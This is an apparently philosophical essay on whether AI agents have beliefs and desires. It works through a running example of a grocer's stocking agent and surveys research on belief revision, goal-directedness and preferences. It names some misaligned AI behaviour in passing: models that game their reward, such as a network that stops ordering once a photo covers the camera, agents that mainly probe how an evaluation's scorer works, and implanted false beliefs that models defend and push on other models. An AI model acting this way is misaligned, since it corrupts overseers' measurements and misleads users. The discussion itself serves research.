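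The first two steps are both controversial. Some philosophers reject the first, arguing that people can't choose their beliefs and so can't be obliged to revise them. Helton answers that people ought to feel remorse when they have needlessly hurt someone, whether or not they can feel it at will. She supports the second step with the example of someone who can't read Mandarin and so has no rational duty to change her mind because of a Mandarin text in front of her. The philosopher Sharon Ryan had objected that someone may love a friend too much to believe that the friend is a thief, even though they clearly ought to believe it. Helton replies that the obstacle here is a mental state, affection, and that the loyal friend has every mechanism needed to revise the belief and would do so if the affection faded.

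Helton's hardest case is Sheryl, who learns that the local farmers' market is on Fridays and then suffers a small brain lesion that leaves her unable to revise this one view. The market moves to Sundays. Sheryl sees the flyers, hears about the move from friends and wanders into the market one Sunday, but she still turns up every Friday with her shopping bags. She sincerely says that the market is on Fridays, acts on it and draws conclusions from it. Most people would say she believes it, but Helton says she doesn't. She argues that none of these abilities guarantees belief, because people can sincerely assert things in self-deception, act on a pretence, and reason from a supposition in a geometry proof. She thinks even all three together may not, and describes a girl in a novel who copes with what her uncle really does to her by sustaining a long and elaborate fantasy that he is a vampire.

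A language model's weights look a lot like Sheryl's lesion. In ordinary use, the network can't change them, whatever it reads. If they hold the information that the market is on Fridays, it will still be there after a thousand users have told the model the new day. By Helton's criterion, nothing a model learned in training seems to be a belief.

One can reply that the grocer's agent can revise its belief without any change to its weights. When it reads a flyer with the new date, it can plan its deliveries for Sunday, which Sheryl can't do. Goldstein and Levinstein locate a model's representations in its activations, the temporary patterns of activity that arise as it processes a text, and distinguish these from the more permanent weights. The activations depend on the context as well as the weights, so they can change as soon as the flyer arrives. The network also already has the mechanism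 that changes them, as Helton requires.

The reply works for the length of a session. After that, an agent without external memory goes back to giving Friday as the date, and a defender of Helton could say that the new date had only masked the old view. I think it is fairer to compare this change to forgetting.

Someone who learns the new date and forgets it overnight has revised their belief but not retained the revision. An agent that saves a note about the market and reads it before planning has done both. Helton's requirement is therefore a reason to attribute beliefs to the whole running system rather than to the weights, as is the connection between belief and action.

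### Whether coherence is required of a model

A parrot that knows there is only one cracker has made a mistake if it gives a probability of 0.69 to the cracker being in box B and 0.6 to it being in box A. It is less obvious that a language model has made a mistake if its probabilities don't add up. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes irrational things, which fail to meet a standard that applies to them, from arational things, such as toasters, to which the standard doesn't apply.

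They think that a model trained only to predict text is also arational. Its task is to match its training text, which is full of contradictions, so incoherent states may be just what the task requires. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions. If engineers then train the model to be truthful, truth becomes the standard for its states. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so norms of coherence now apply.

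To apply such norms to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues need a way to get from the probabilities of words to the probability of a claim. They propose asking the model whether the claim is true and comparing the total probability of all the ways of assenting with that of all the ways of dissenting:

credence = assent / (assent + dissent)

Suppose the question is whether the cracker is in box B. If "yes", "yeah" and similar replies have a total probability of 0.55, "no" and its equivalents have 0.25, and evasive replies have 0.2, then the model's credence is 0.55 / 0.8, or about 0.69. This method is one attempt to solve the bridging problem that Keeling and Street considered intractable. It measures only what a model reveals in its answers, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that it would fail for a model that lies.

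Their argument that credences should obey the laws of probability comes from the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to "the cracker is in A" and also 0.6 to "the cracker is not in A". One can measure its inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between each credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Wherever the cracker is, the total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, while credences of 0.5 in each claim would give 0.5. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, meaning one that breaks the laws of probability, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts are. A system that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent.

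Hofweber and colleagues do not extend this to revision over time. Bayes' theorem gives a rule for responding to evidence, and they find it unclear what would count as evidence for a language model, which doesn't perceive anything. When engineers edit or retrain a model, its beliefs may change, but the change is imposed from outside and is not a rational response by the model. That seems right for the weights, but it is less convincing for an agent that opens a box and receives a camera image, because the image bears on where the cracker is just as the parrot's glance does. They allow that future models may fall under such norms once someone works out what counts as evidence for them, and an agent with a camera and a record of what it saw is a plausible place to start.

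### Changing a fact and its consequences

If the weights hold a long-term picture of the world, correcting one fact should correct whatever follows from it. Early results were discouraging. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that required "B is A". A model trained on sentences that named a composer and then a piece of music might fail to name the composer when given the piece. Models answered such questions much better when the sentence was in the context.

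In the same year, Roi Cohen and colleagues studied the "ripple effects" of editing a fact in a model's weights. If an edit gives a person a new brother, for instance, the model's answer to who that brother's siblings are should also change. Editing methods of the time often changed the target fact but not its consequences, and stating the new fact in the context worked better.

Further training can sometimes spread a change in one belief to others. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson trained small language models on artificial texts and then on text the models had generated. The models' degrees of belief gradually became more coherent, and this self-training also seemed to carry a new piece of evidence through to related beliefs.

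Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, put much larger models through a more demanding set of tests. They took 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe each of them in one of three ways:

- **Prompting:** they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the most effective one.
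- **Direct editing:** they changed the weights with AlphaEdit, a method that replaces one stored association with another.
- **Synthetic documents:** they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One of the claims was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. To see whether the claim affected answers on related topics, the researchers asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Prompting and synthetic documents usually affected the answers to such questions, though less so for the most absurd claims. Direct editing did poorly throughout.

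The researchers challenged the implanted beliefs by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often dropped the claim, but models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the second model that it was true. In a test with another model, Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning also had almost no effect on the implanted beliefs.

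Slocum and colleagues also examined internal activity. A standard truth probe tended to classify the implanted claims as true after either prompting or training on documents. They then trained another probe to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements, and tested it on subjects outside its training data. It detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events. The most plausible falsehoods were indistinguishable from knowledge, at least to a linear probe. Absurd ones were less well integrated. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

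Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to challenge as a sign of deep belief, whereas Helton holds that a state no evidence could shift is not a belief. A model that still recommends 450 °F after four rounds of sound objections is uncomfortably similar to Sheryl. But it was also trained on 40,000 documents in favour of 450 °F, and a person who had read that many might reasonably trust them over one stubborn critic. The two views are compatible if a belief should withstand mere pressure but give way to good evidence. Evidence that cakes repeatedly burn at 450 °F would test this better than an argument would.

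### Making the context more convincing

Claims given in a prompt are easy to replace but shallow, while training makes them deeper but takes a separate run for each claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to combine the advantages. They trained a single model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by the relevant fact in a marked slot in the prompt. They wanted the model to treat any fact in the slot as something it already knew, even if that fact had not appeared in training.

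A response counted as showing belief only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the original model did this 9 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 65 per cent after training with 100 facts and to 86 per cent with 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the trend was weaker on facts from public datasets.

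The researchers also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's internal activity, using the method that Gurnee and colleagues had applied to Claude. In the original model, these words were much more active when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained a true one. In the trained model, they were about as rare with a false fact as with a true one. But the trained model was more likely than one trained on a single fact to back down when a user repeatedly challenged it. Further training that rewarded it for not mentioning the prompt raised its scores, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, because the training targeted what they measure.

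Forgetting where beliefs came from isn't obviously an improvement for a system that has to revise them. When the grocer's agent learns about the rag, it can withdraw the claim that "box A is empty" if it knows the claim came from a camera, but not if it treats the claim as general knowledge. An agent would do better to rely fully on a note when acting and still be able to say where the note came from.

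### Learning after deployment

A more ambitious remedy is to update the weights using the agent's own experience. Plaat and colleagues describe a cycle in which agents act, record what happens, and supply the records as new training data. In robotics, engineers already use sequences of actions and feedback to update the weights of models that link vision and language to movement. The grocer's agent might train overnight on the day's searches and deliveries, and have more accurate beliefs the next morning about where crackers usually are.

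The records need checking before anyone trains on them. If the agent overlooks a cracker in A, records that A is empty and then trains on that record, its mistake becomes part of the system that interprets the next search. Plaat and colleagues warn that such feedback loops may destabilise learning, and call for people or automated checks to validate the data.

Training can also damage knowledge unrelated to the new fact. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether various things were real or fictional, including famous inventions such as Hogwarts and made-up names such as the Ondari River. Models trained on documents about one false fact lost much of the original model's ability to tell the difference, while the model trained on many facts in the marked slot kept most of it. A shop that retrained its agent every night on a few local facts would have to check after each training run that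 the agent could still tell real things from fictional ones.

For now, it makes sense to choose where to store a fact by how quickly it changes. The weights suit facts that hardly ever change, the context suits what the agent has just seen, and notes suit everything in between. When these sources disagree, the agent has to decide which to trust. A note from this morning should usually override a packing guide from the training text, but a note from last year may be so outdated that the agent would do better without it.

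## What could serve as desires

The grocer's agent can track its crackers accurately, but the records alone give it no reason to order any. The agent also needs something that ranks a full shelf above an empty one and moves it to fill the shelf. In a hungry parrot, a desire does this. If someone tapes the cracker box shut, the parrot still wants a cracker and tries the bag on the table. It stops trying once it is full or crackers have made it ill. Outcome devaluation experiments test for this change.

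Five things in or around a present-day AI system might play the same part.

| Candidate | Does it represent an outcome? | Does it persist when the means change? | Does it alter when the outcome is reached or loses its value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Not in the running system, as far as anyone has shown | Only its effects on the weights remain | No |
| Reward signal | It scores outcomes, but from outside the network | Yes, for as long as training lasts | Only if engineers write the scoring rule that way |
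| Instruction in the prompt | Yes, in words | Often, while it stays in the context | The text stays the same, so the model has to notice |
| Preferences left by training | Possibly, as a ranking of outcomes | Some evidence from text, little from action | Mostly untested |
| Explicit goal store | Yes, as an entry in a file | Yes, until something deletes the entry | Yes, if the program updates it |

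### Training objectives and rewards

The simplest answer is that a language model wants whatever its training optimised. In the first phase of training, this would be a low loss, the number that measures how badly the model predicted the text. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt this answer in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Evolution favoured rats that spread their genes, but it did so by producing rats that wanted food and mates, and nobody expects a rat to think about its genes. Similarly, the training program computes the loss, and that program isn't running when the trained model answers a user. A trained model might still represent good prediction as an outcome and act to achieve it, but researchers would have to find this in the model, because the training objective alone is no evidence of it.

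The reward signal seems closer to a desire, since it often scores results in the world. In reinforcement learning, a program scores what the system did and then makes high-scoring actions more likely. One of the simplest versions changes each weight as follows:

new weight = old weight + step size × reward × g

Here g is how fast the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises as that weight increases. The reward is a multiplier in the training program's arithmetic. The rule works the same way whether or not the network receives the reward as an input or has any internal state about reward.

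Engineers could train the grocer's agent with a reward of 1 for every evening on which a camera shows a full shelf. Training could produce any of three networks. One predicts which orders will fill the shelf and chooses those. Another orders forty packets every Monday, which happens to be enough. The third predicts which orders will make the scoring program output a 1 and chooses those. All three earn the full reward, so the reward does not favour one over another.

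The three networks behave differently outside training. If customers start buying twice as many crackers, the Monday network leaves the shelf empty. If someone tapes a photograph of a full shelf over the camera, the network that predicts scores can stop ordering, while the one that predicts stock keeps ordering. Reward shaped all three networks, but only the one that predicts scores wants reward.

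Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a real example in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The agent had learned to go right, although they had rewarded it for getting coins. Agents can also make the scoring itself a target. METR reported in August 2026 that a group of AI agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how an evaluation's scorer worked.

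The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning can produce agents. Such a system's outputs affect its later inputs, and training teaches it to choose outputs that lead to good results over a series of exchanges. Butlin thinks this meets plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Some systems also use a model of their surroundings to search ahead through possible actions, and he holds that these can reasonably be described as able to act for reasons.

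Butlin's argument doesn't require the resulting agent to want reward, and it fits the distinction between cached values and means-end selection fairly well. An agent with one stored number per lever may be a minimal agent in his sense, but the number doesn't represent a cracker or any other outcome. An agent that searches ahead has to compare the outcomes its actions would lead to, and whatever ranks those outcomes is a much better candidate for a desire.

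### What an instruction adds

"Keep at least ten packets of crackers on the shelf" describes an outcome and leaves the means open. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how such an instruction steers a model. They drew mazes in text and told GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model did about as well when they rotated or mirrored a maze, or swapped the start and the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key first in all 100 runs. It evidently wasn't just repeating a fixed sequence of moves.

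The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its moves off the shortest routes went towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the instruction. The results show that something besides the prompt also steered the agent, though it may not amount to a desire for keys.

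They also trained a probe to predict the goal square's position from the model's internal activity. Its predictions were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes. But an internal state that registers this position functions as a belief about the maze rather than a desire, since an agent told to avoid the square would need the same information. Finding the desire would require finding what makes the agent approach the square.

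An instruction has a similar limitation, since it states what somebody else wants. After only its first phase of training, a network might respond to the grocer's sentence by adding more rules for shop assistants. Later training makes it do what the sentence asks. The instruction and this trained tendency together are therefore the better candidate for a desire. Similarly, a new employee may want to do her job well and learn each morning which tasks that involves.

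The sentence also stays in the context after the shelf is full, whereas a parrot's appetite fades as it eats, so the agent has to compare the sentence with the stock to work out that nothing is left to do. A change in value is harder to handle. Suppose the agent reads that the manufacturer has recalled the crackers because they contain glass. If it keeps ordering because the prompt says ten packets, the wording controls its behaviour much as a lever controls a habitual rat's. If it stops and tells the grocer, it is treating the ten packets as a means to something it ranks higher, such as serving the grocer or keeping customers safe.

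### Preferences that training leaves behind

Some tendencies show up across many prompts. Daily Nous (2025), a news site for philosophers, reprints part of a welfare assessment that Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models. In several kinds of experiment, Claude tended to avoid tasks that might contribute to harm outside the conversation, and it favoured creative work, helping people and discussing philosophy. Eleos AI, an organisation that Butlin runs with the philosopher Robert Long, carried out part of the assessment.

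Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences on a larger scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. Each model had to say which outcome it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair several times, in both orders, and fitted a utility to every outcome. They treated each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², which gives

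P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the distance between the means into a probability. If a parrot has a mean of 1 and a goldfish a mean of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time. If one set of utilities predicts choices that the researchers held back from the fitting, then the model's choices follow a common ranking.

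Larger models' choices fitted such a ranking better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

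Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether models value means for their ends. They wrote 20 small scenarios in which one starting situation was more likely than another to lead to a good ending, for instance with a probability of 70 per cent rather than 20 per cent. Larger models gave the starting situations utilities that better matched the endings they were likely to lead to. When the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, the match disappeared. This is some evidence that models value certain situations for what they lead to, but the models only ranked descriptions and didn't have to bring anything about.

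A system can rank options consistently without wanting any of them. If a program always picks whichever description comes first in the alphabet, its choices never form a cycle, but it doesn't want any of the things described. The models' rankings do depend on what the descriptions say, but they could come from a stable picture of what a decent assistant would say. Mazeika and colleagues rely mainly on stated preferences, so their results can't easily distinguish such a picture from a state that would move an agent to act.

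When answers are averaged over both orders, a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent between the two outcomes. This is a sensible way to remove a bias from the ranking, but the resulting utilities don't show how much a single answer depends on the layout of the question, and a single answer may be all an agent has to act on.

Their most striking numbers should be read with similar care. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference when asked directly. The researchers calculated this rate by fitting a curve to each country's lives, U(N) = a ln N + b. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), so a rate of ten to one needs a difference in b of only 2.3a. If a model's answers hardly depend on the number of lives, a is small, and even a slight preference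 between countries produces an enormous exchange rate.

Models' preferences may also be less consistent when choices form a sequence. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard economics problem in which a job seeker must accept a wage offer or wait for a better one. The models' answers were harder to explain by any consistent set of preferences than their answers in simpler tasks, and the preferences were more fragile. Ordering stock every week also involves a sequence of choices, so it is more like the job search than like choosing between two sentences.

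Whether any of this counts as desire depends partly on one's theory of desire. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald discuss interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing it does. On this view, a network needs neither a particular internal state nor consciousness to have desires. Their own evidence is that language models can invent a new name for a new thing and keep using it. This would make sense if a model intended to refer to the thing, and is harder to explain if it only passes on the meanings in its training text.

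Lederman and Simon Goldstein later took an interpretationist approach to ChatGPT in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). On this approach, the fitted utilities would be good evidence of desire if they also predicted what an agent did with tools, but Mazeika and colleagues did not test whether they did. A designer needs more than an interpretationist does, because she has to build whatever produces the behaviour.

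A designer could avoid some of the uncertainty about a system's goal by writing the goal down. An explicit goal store might contain the entry "at least ten packets on the shelf, importance 8, not yet met". Engineers can read the entry, and a program can mark it as met after a delivery or lower its importance after a recall. But the entry is a desire only if the rest of the system compares possible actions by whether they would satisfy it, and if changing the entry changes what the system does.

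### Two reasons to go left

Identifying a state that makes an agent act does not show what the agent wants. Suppose an animal faces two boxes and always goes to the left one. It may want a cracker and believe the left box contains one, or it may want a nut and believe the left box contains a nut. It may also just have a habit of going left. Repeating the same trial a thousand times would not distinguish these explanations.

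If an experimenter visibly swaps the boxes, an animal that wants a cracker follows it to the right, and so does an animal that wants a nut. The swap therefore shows only whether the choice depends on the contents. To tell the two desires apart, the experimenter has to do something that affects crackers and nuts differently.

| Change before the next choice | Wants a cracker | Wants a nut | Has a habit of going left |
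|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the boxes in full view | Right | Right | Left |
| Let it eat its fill of crackers | No reason to go left | Left | Left |
| Show it a nut on the left and a cracker on the right | Right | Left | Left |

Feeding an animal crackers shows whether it is the one that wants a cracker, but doesn't distinguish between the other two. Using the swap as well distinguishes all three, provided the animal sees the swap and eating crackers doesn't also make it want nuts less.

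Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two often lets one predict the third. Researchers who study animals usually have a good idea of what an animal wants, because most animals want to eat, mate and stay safe. They can then infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both beliefs and desires are uncertain, and one sentence in the prompt can change both. If an experimenter writes that some crackers are stale, the model may represent them as stale, value them less, or take the sentence as a cue to play someone who dislikes crackers.

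As Smith and colleagues point out, models that only converse pose a further problem because their statements are also their actions. If a person says a box is empty and then reaches into it, her action shows that she doesn't believe what she said. When a chatbot contradicts itself, there is no separate action to show which statement it acts on. This is a reason to run the cracker and nut experiment on agents with tools, for which opening a box uses resources and is clearly different from talking about it.

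### Scoring behaviour against a goal

If an experimenter already has a goal in mind, she can measure how well it explains what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, based such a measure on Daniel Dennett's view that people may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. They define the goal-directedness of a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, towards a utility function U as

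MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, where entropy is a measure of randomness. D stands for each decision, and n_D is the number of options it offers. The maximum runs over a set of model policies π′, which contains, for each level of success at U that the agent could achieve, the most random policy that reaches that level. The formula measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's choices than the assumption that all options are equally likely.

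In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model policy also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Using natural logarithms, its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50, and guessing scores log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0.

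Rescaling the utility doesn't change the score, so it makes no difference whether the cheese is worth 1 or 100. The score is 0 for any outcome the agent can't affect. But a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure rewards any reliable connection between the choices and the utility, whether the choices raise the utility or lower it. In Hershberger's reversed runway, a chick that always walked towards the food cup, and so never reached it, would get the highest possible score for pursuing food. MacDermott and colleagues say one could make the score negative for behaviour that does worse than chance. This would correct the chick's score, but we still couldn't tell from it how the chick chooses.

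The measure also doesn't settle whether the agent wants the cracker or the nut. If both were always in the same box, a utility function for crackers and one for nuts would get identical scores. MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to cases where the goal is unknown by searching a class of utility functions, but these two would remain tied until someone put the cracker and the nut in different boxes.

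A low score is ambiguous too. The mouse that misses the cheese one time in five may be only mildly interested in cheese, or it may have a bad sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate motivation from ability by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

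goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full use of ability − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy, so a careful builder would repeat them. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers had it separately estimate the height of one block, then simulated the towers it would build if it made errors of the same size. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17 and the model's actual towers 16.5 (the figures are invented). Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75.

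Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities on some tasks, although there were never more than five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to fully using their abilities, and the models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks.

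Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The second prompt resembles a weak devaluation test because it lowers the stated value of the result. But a model that imitates unmotivated people could also do worse when given that prompt.

The measure is accurate only if the separate tasks bring out everything a model can do. It also covers only the goal in the prompt, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Training may have given the models other goals, such as keeping their answers short, which would discourage repeated measurements. A score of 0.75 might then come from a strong desire for a tall tower competing with a desire to finish quickly. The experiments left out models trained to reason at length because these often made up the environment's replies. The scores are therefore a poor guide to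 current agents.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

In their 2025 paper *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that observers can measure goal-directedness objectively. Arghal and colleagues summarise the paper's objections to behavioural measures as problems with underspecified goals, coarse goals, uncertainty and settings with several agents. All of these problems could arise in the grocer's shop. "Keep the shop well stocked" doesn't specify how many crackers are enough, and a scorer who picks a number is measuring the agent against her own interpretation. If the agent orders too few packets, it may have been unsure about the stock. If a second agent places half of the orders, the full shelf may reflect a goal that neither agent has by itself.

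These objections are serious for a single score meant to apply everywhere, but weaker for a narrow comparison, such as whether an agent stops ordering crackers after a recall but keeps ordering nuts. In a narrow comparison, the experimenter can specify in advance what each hypothesis predicts.

Alexis Bellot and colleagues, also in 2025, proved mathematical bounds on what anyone can learn about an agent from its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues explain that the limits arise when the agent's internal model of the world differs from the real environment, and when the agent faces conditions unlike those in which people observed it. Suppose the grocer's agent always orders from the more expensive of two suppliers. An observer who assumes the agent knows the prices will conclude that it values something about that supplier more than money. But if its price list is out of date, it may want the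 cheapest crackers and believe that this supplier sells them. And if both suppliers have always delivered on time, an observer can't tell from the agent's orders what it would do during a strike.

Reading an agent's beliefs from its internal activity could narrow the first gap. Arghal and colleagues used their probe to reconstruct the whole maze as the agent seemed to represent it. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. An observer who saw only the moves might have concluded from these mistakes that the agent was not pursuing the goal, when it may have been heading for where it believed the goal was.

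Some of the matches could be coincidence, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal in an open maze. Over all moves, the reconstructed map fitted 82.5 per cent of the agent's choices, slightly less than the real maze, which fitted about 87 per cent. Editing the model's activity changed the agent's moves only when the researchers edited every layer at once, so it is also less clear than in the Othello experiment that the agent used the states the probe had read to choose its moves.

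## Choosing actions from beliefs and ends

An agent with an accurate map and a clear goal can still make the wrong move, because something has to combine the two. Decision theory has a general rule for this. For each action a, the agent takes every outcome o that might follow, multiplies the value of that outcome by its probability given the action, and adds up the results:

score(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × V(o)

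The agent then takes the action with the highest score. The probabilities P come from its beliefs about what its actions do, and the values V come from its desires. The choice between a cracker lever and a nut lever was a simple case of this rule.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use an example that leaves more room for mistakes. A mouse stands on the middle square of three. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time and slides to the other side the rest of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and an empty square 0, the scores are:

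right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70  
left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The mouse should step right. The same sum gives the best step when an experimenter moves the cheese or makes the ice more slippery.

| Situation | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese on the left with probability 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Ice reverses the step 75 per cent of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |
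| Both changes together | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that always ran towards the place more likely to have cheese would choose correctly in the first two rows and wrongly in the last two. Hershberger's chicks faced much the same situation as the mouse in the third row, and most of them kept running towards the food.

Most real decisions take several steps, and the score of the first step depends on the steps that follow. With four possible moves at each step, there are more than a million sequences of ten moves, so an agent can rarely check them all.

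### Where the calculation can happen

The most transparent way to choose actions from beliefs and ends is an explicit search. An engineer could give the grocer's agent a small program that simulates next week's sales, tries every order from zero to a hundred packets, and picks the one with the best average result. The predictions, the values and the comparison would be separate pieces of code, so the engineer could change any of them without touching the others.

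The calculation can also happen inside a trained network. Nothing in a network is labelled as a prediction or a value, and one pattern of activity may serve as both, so researchers have to look for predictions and values by probing and editing the network.

A language model can also do some of its reasoning in writing. Before it orders stock, it might write that supplier A is closed on Mondays, that supplier B charges more but delivers the next day, and that the shelf will be empty by Tuesday. This text becomes part of its context, so its conclusion can depend on each step. Engineers now train many models to write out such reasoning before answering.

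A system with cached values can make the same choice without any such calculation. Researchers can only tell the two apart by changing the situation and observing what the system chooses, or by examining its internal workings.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change how they choose if their actions influenced the world differently. In their example, the mouse is an agent if it starts stepping left once it has learned that the ice usually reverses its steps. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would have the same shape if the pipe were wider.

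To make this precise, they draw a causal diagram with two kinds of variable. Ordinary variables describe a single trial, such as where the mouse steps and whether it gets the cheese. Mechanism variables describe what holds across many trials, such as how slippery the ice is and how the mouse decides. The experimenter makes the ice more slippery, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about it, and checks whether its way of deciding has changed. If it has, the experimenter adds an arrow to the diagram from the ice's mechanism variable to the mouse's. An algorithm uses these arrows to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. The procedure is a mathematical version of the contingency change that psychologists use on rats.

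The definition has some odd results. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat keeps switching the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues conclude that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the trained network generally isn't, because its weights no longer change.

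That verdict fits the agents they had in mind better than it fits the grocer's agent. Suppose a fault in the supplier's order form adds a zero to every quantity. If the agent reads about the fault and enters 4 to get 40 packets, it has adapted to a change in what its action does, even though its weights haven't changed. It then seems to meet the definition, at least for changes it can read about or notice in its results.

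MacDermott and colleagues, whose own measure scores behaviour against a goal, object that the algorithm's answer depends on how someone draws the diagram. It finds an agent when the mouse's diagram includes mechanism variables and none when they are left out, though the two diagrams describe essentially the same situation. Someone must also assume in advance that some variables represent utilities, and the algorithm gives a yes or no answer when a measure of degree might be more suitable. These are good reasons not to use it as a detector, but the experiment behind it still distinguishes a mouse that has some grasp of what its steps do from one that just runs at cheese.

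### What a flexible agent has to encode

An agent that adapts to new effects presumably has some information about what its actions do. It is less obvious that an agent needs this information just to pursue many goals in an unchanging world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a machine can behave intelligently by sensing and reacting to the world without building an internal model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a result against this view in *General agents contain world models* (2025), for agents that can handle a wide enough range of goals.

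Their agent receives a goal, looks at what has happened so far and picks an action. A goal can be a sequence, such as going to the stockroom, then ordering crackers, then returning to the till. It can also offer alternatives, like repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the effects of actions don't change over time. There are at least two actions.
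- The agent sees the complete state and never chooses at random.
- For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues showed that someone who only watches which actions the agent picks for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ with

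|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

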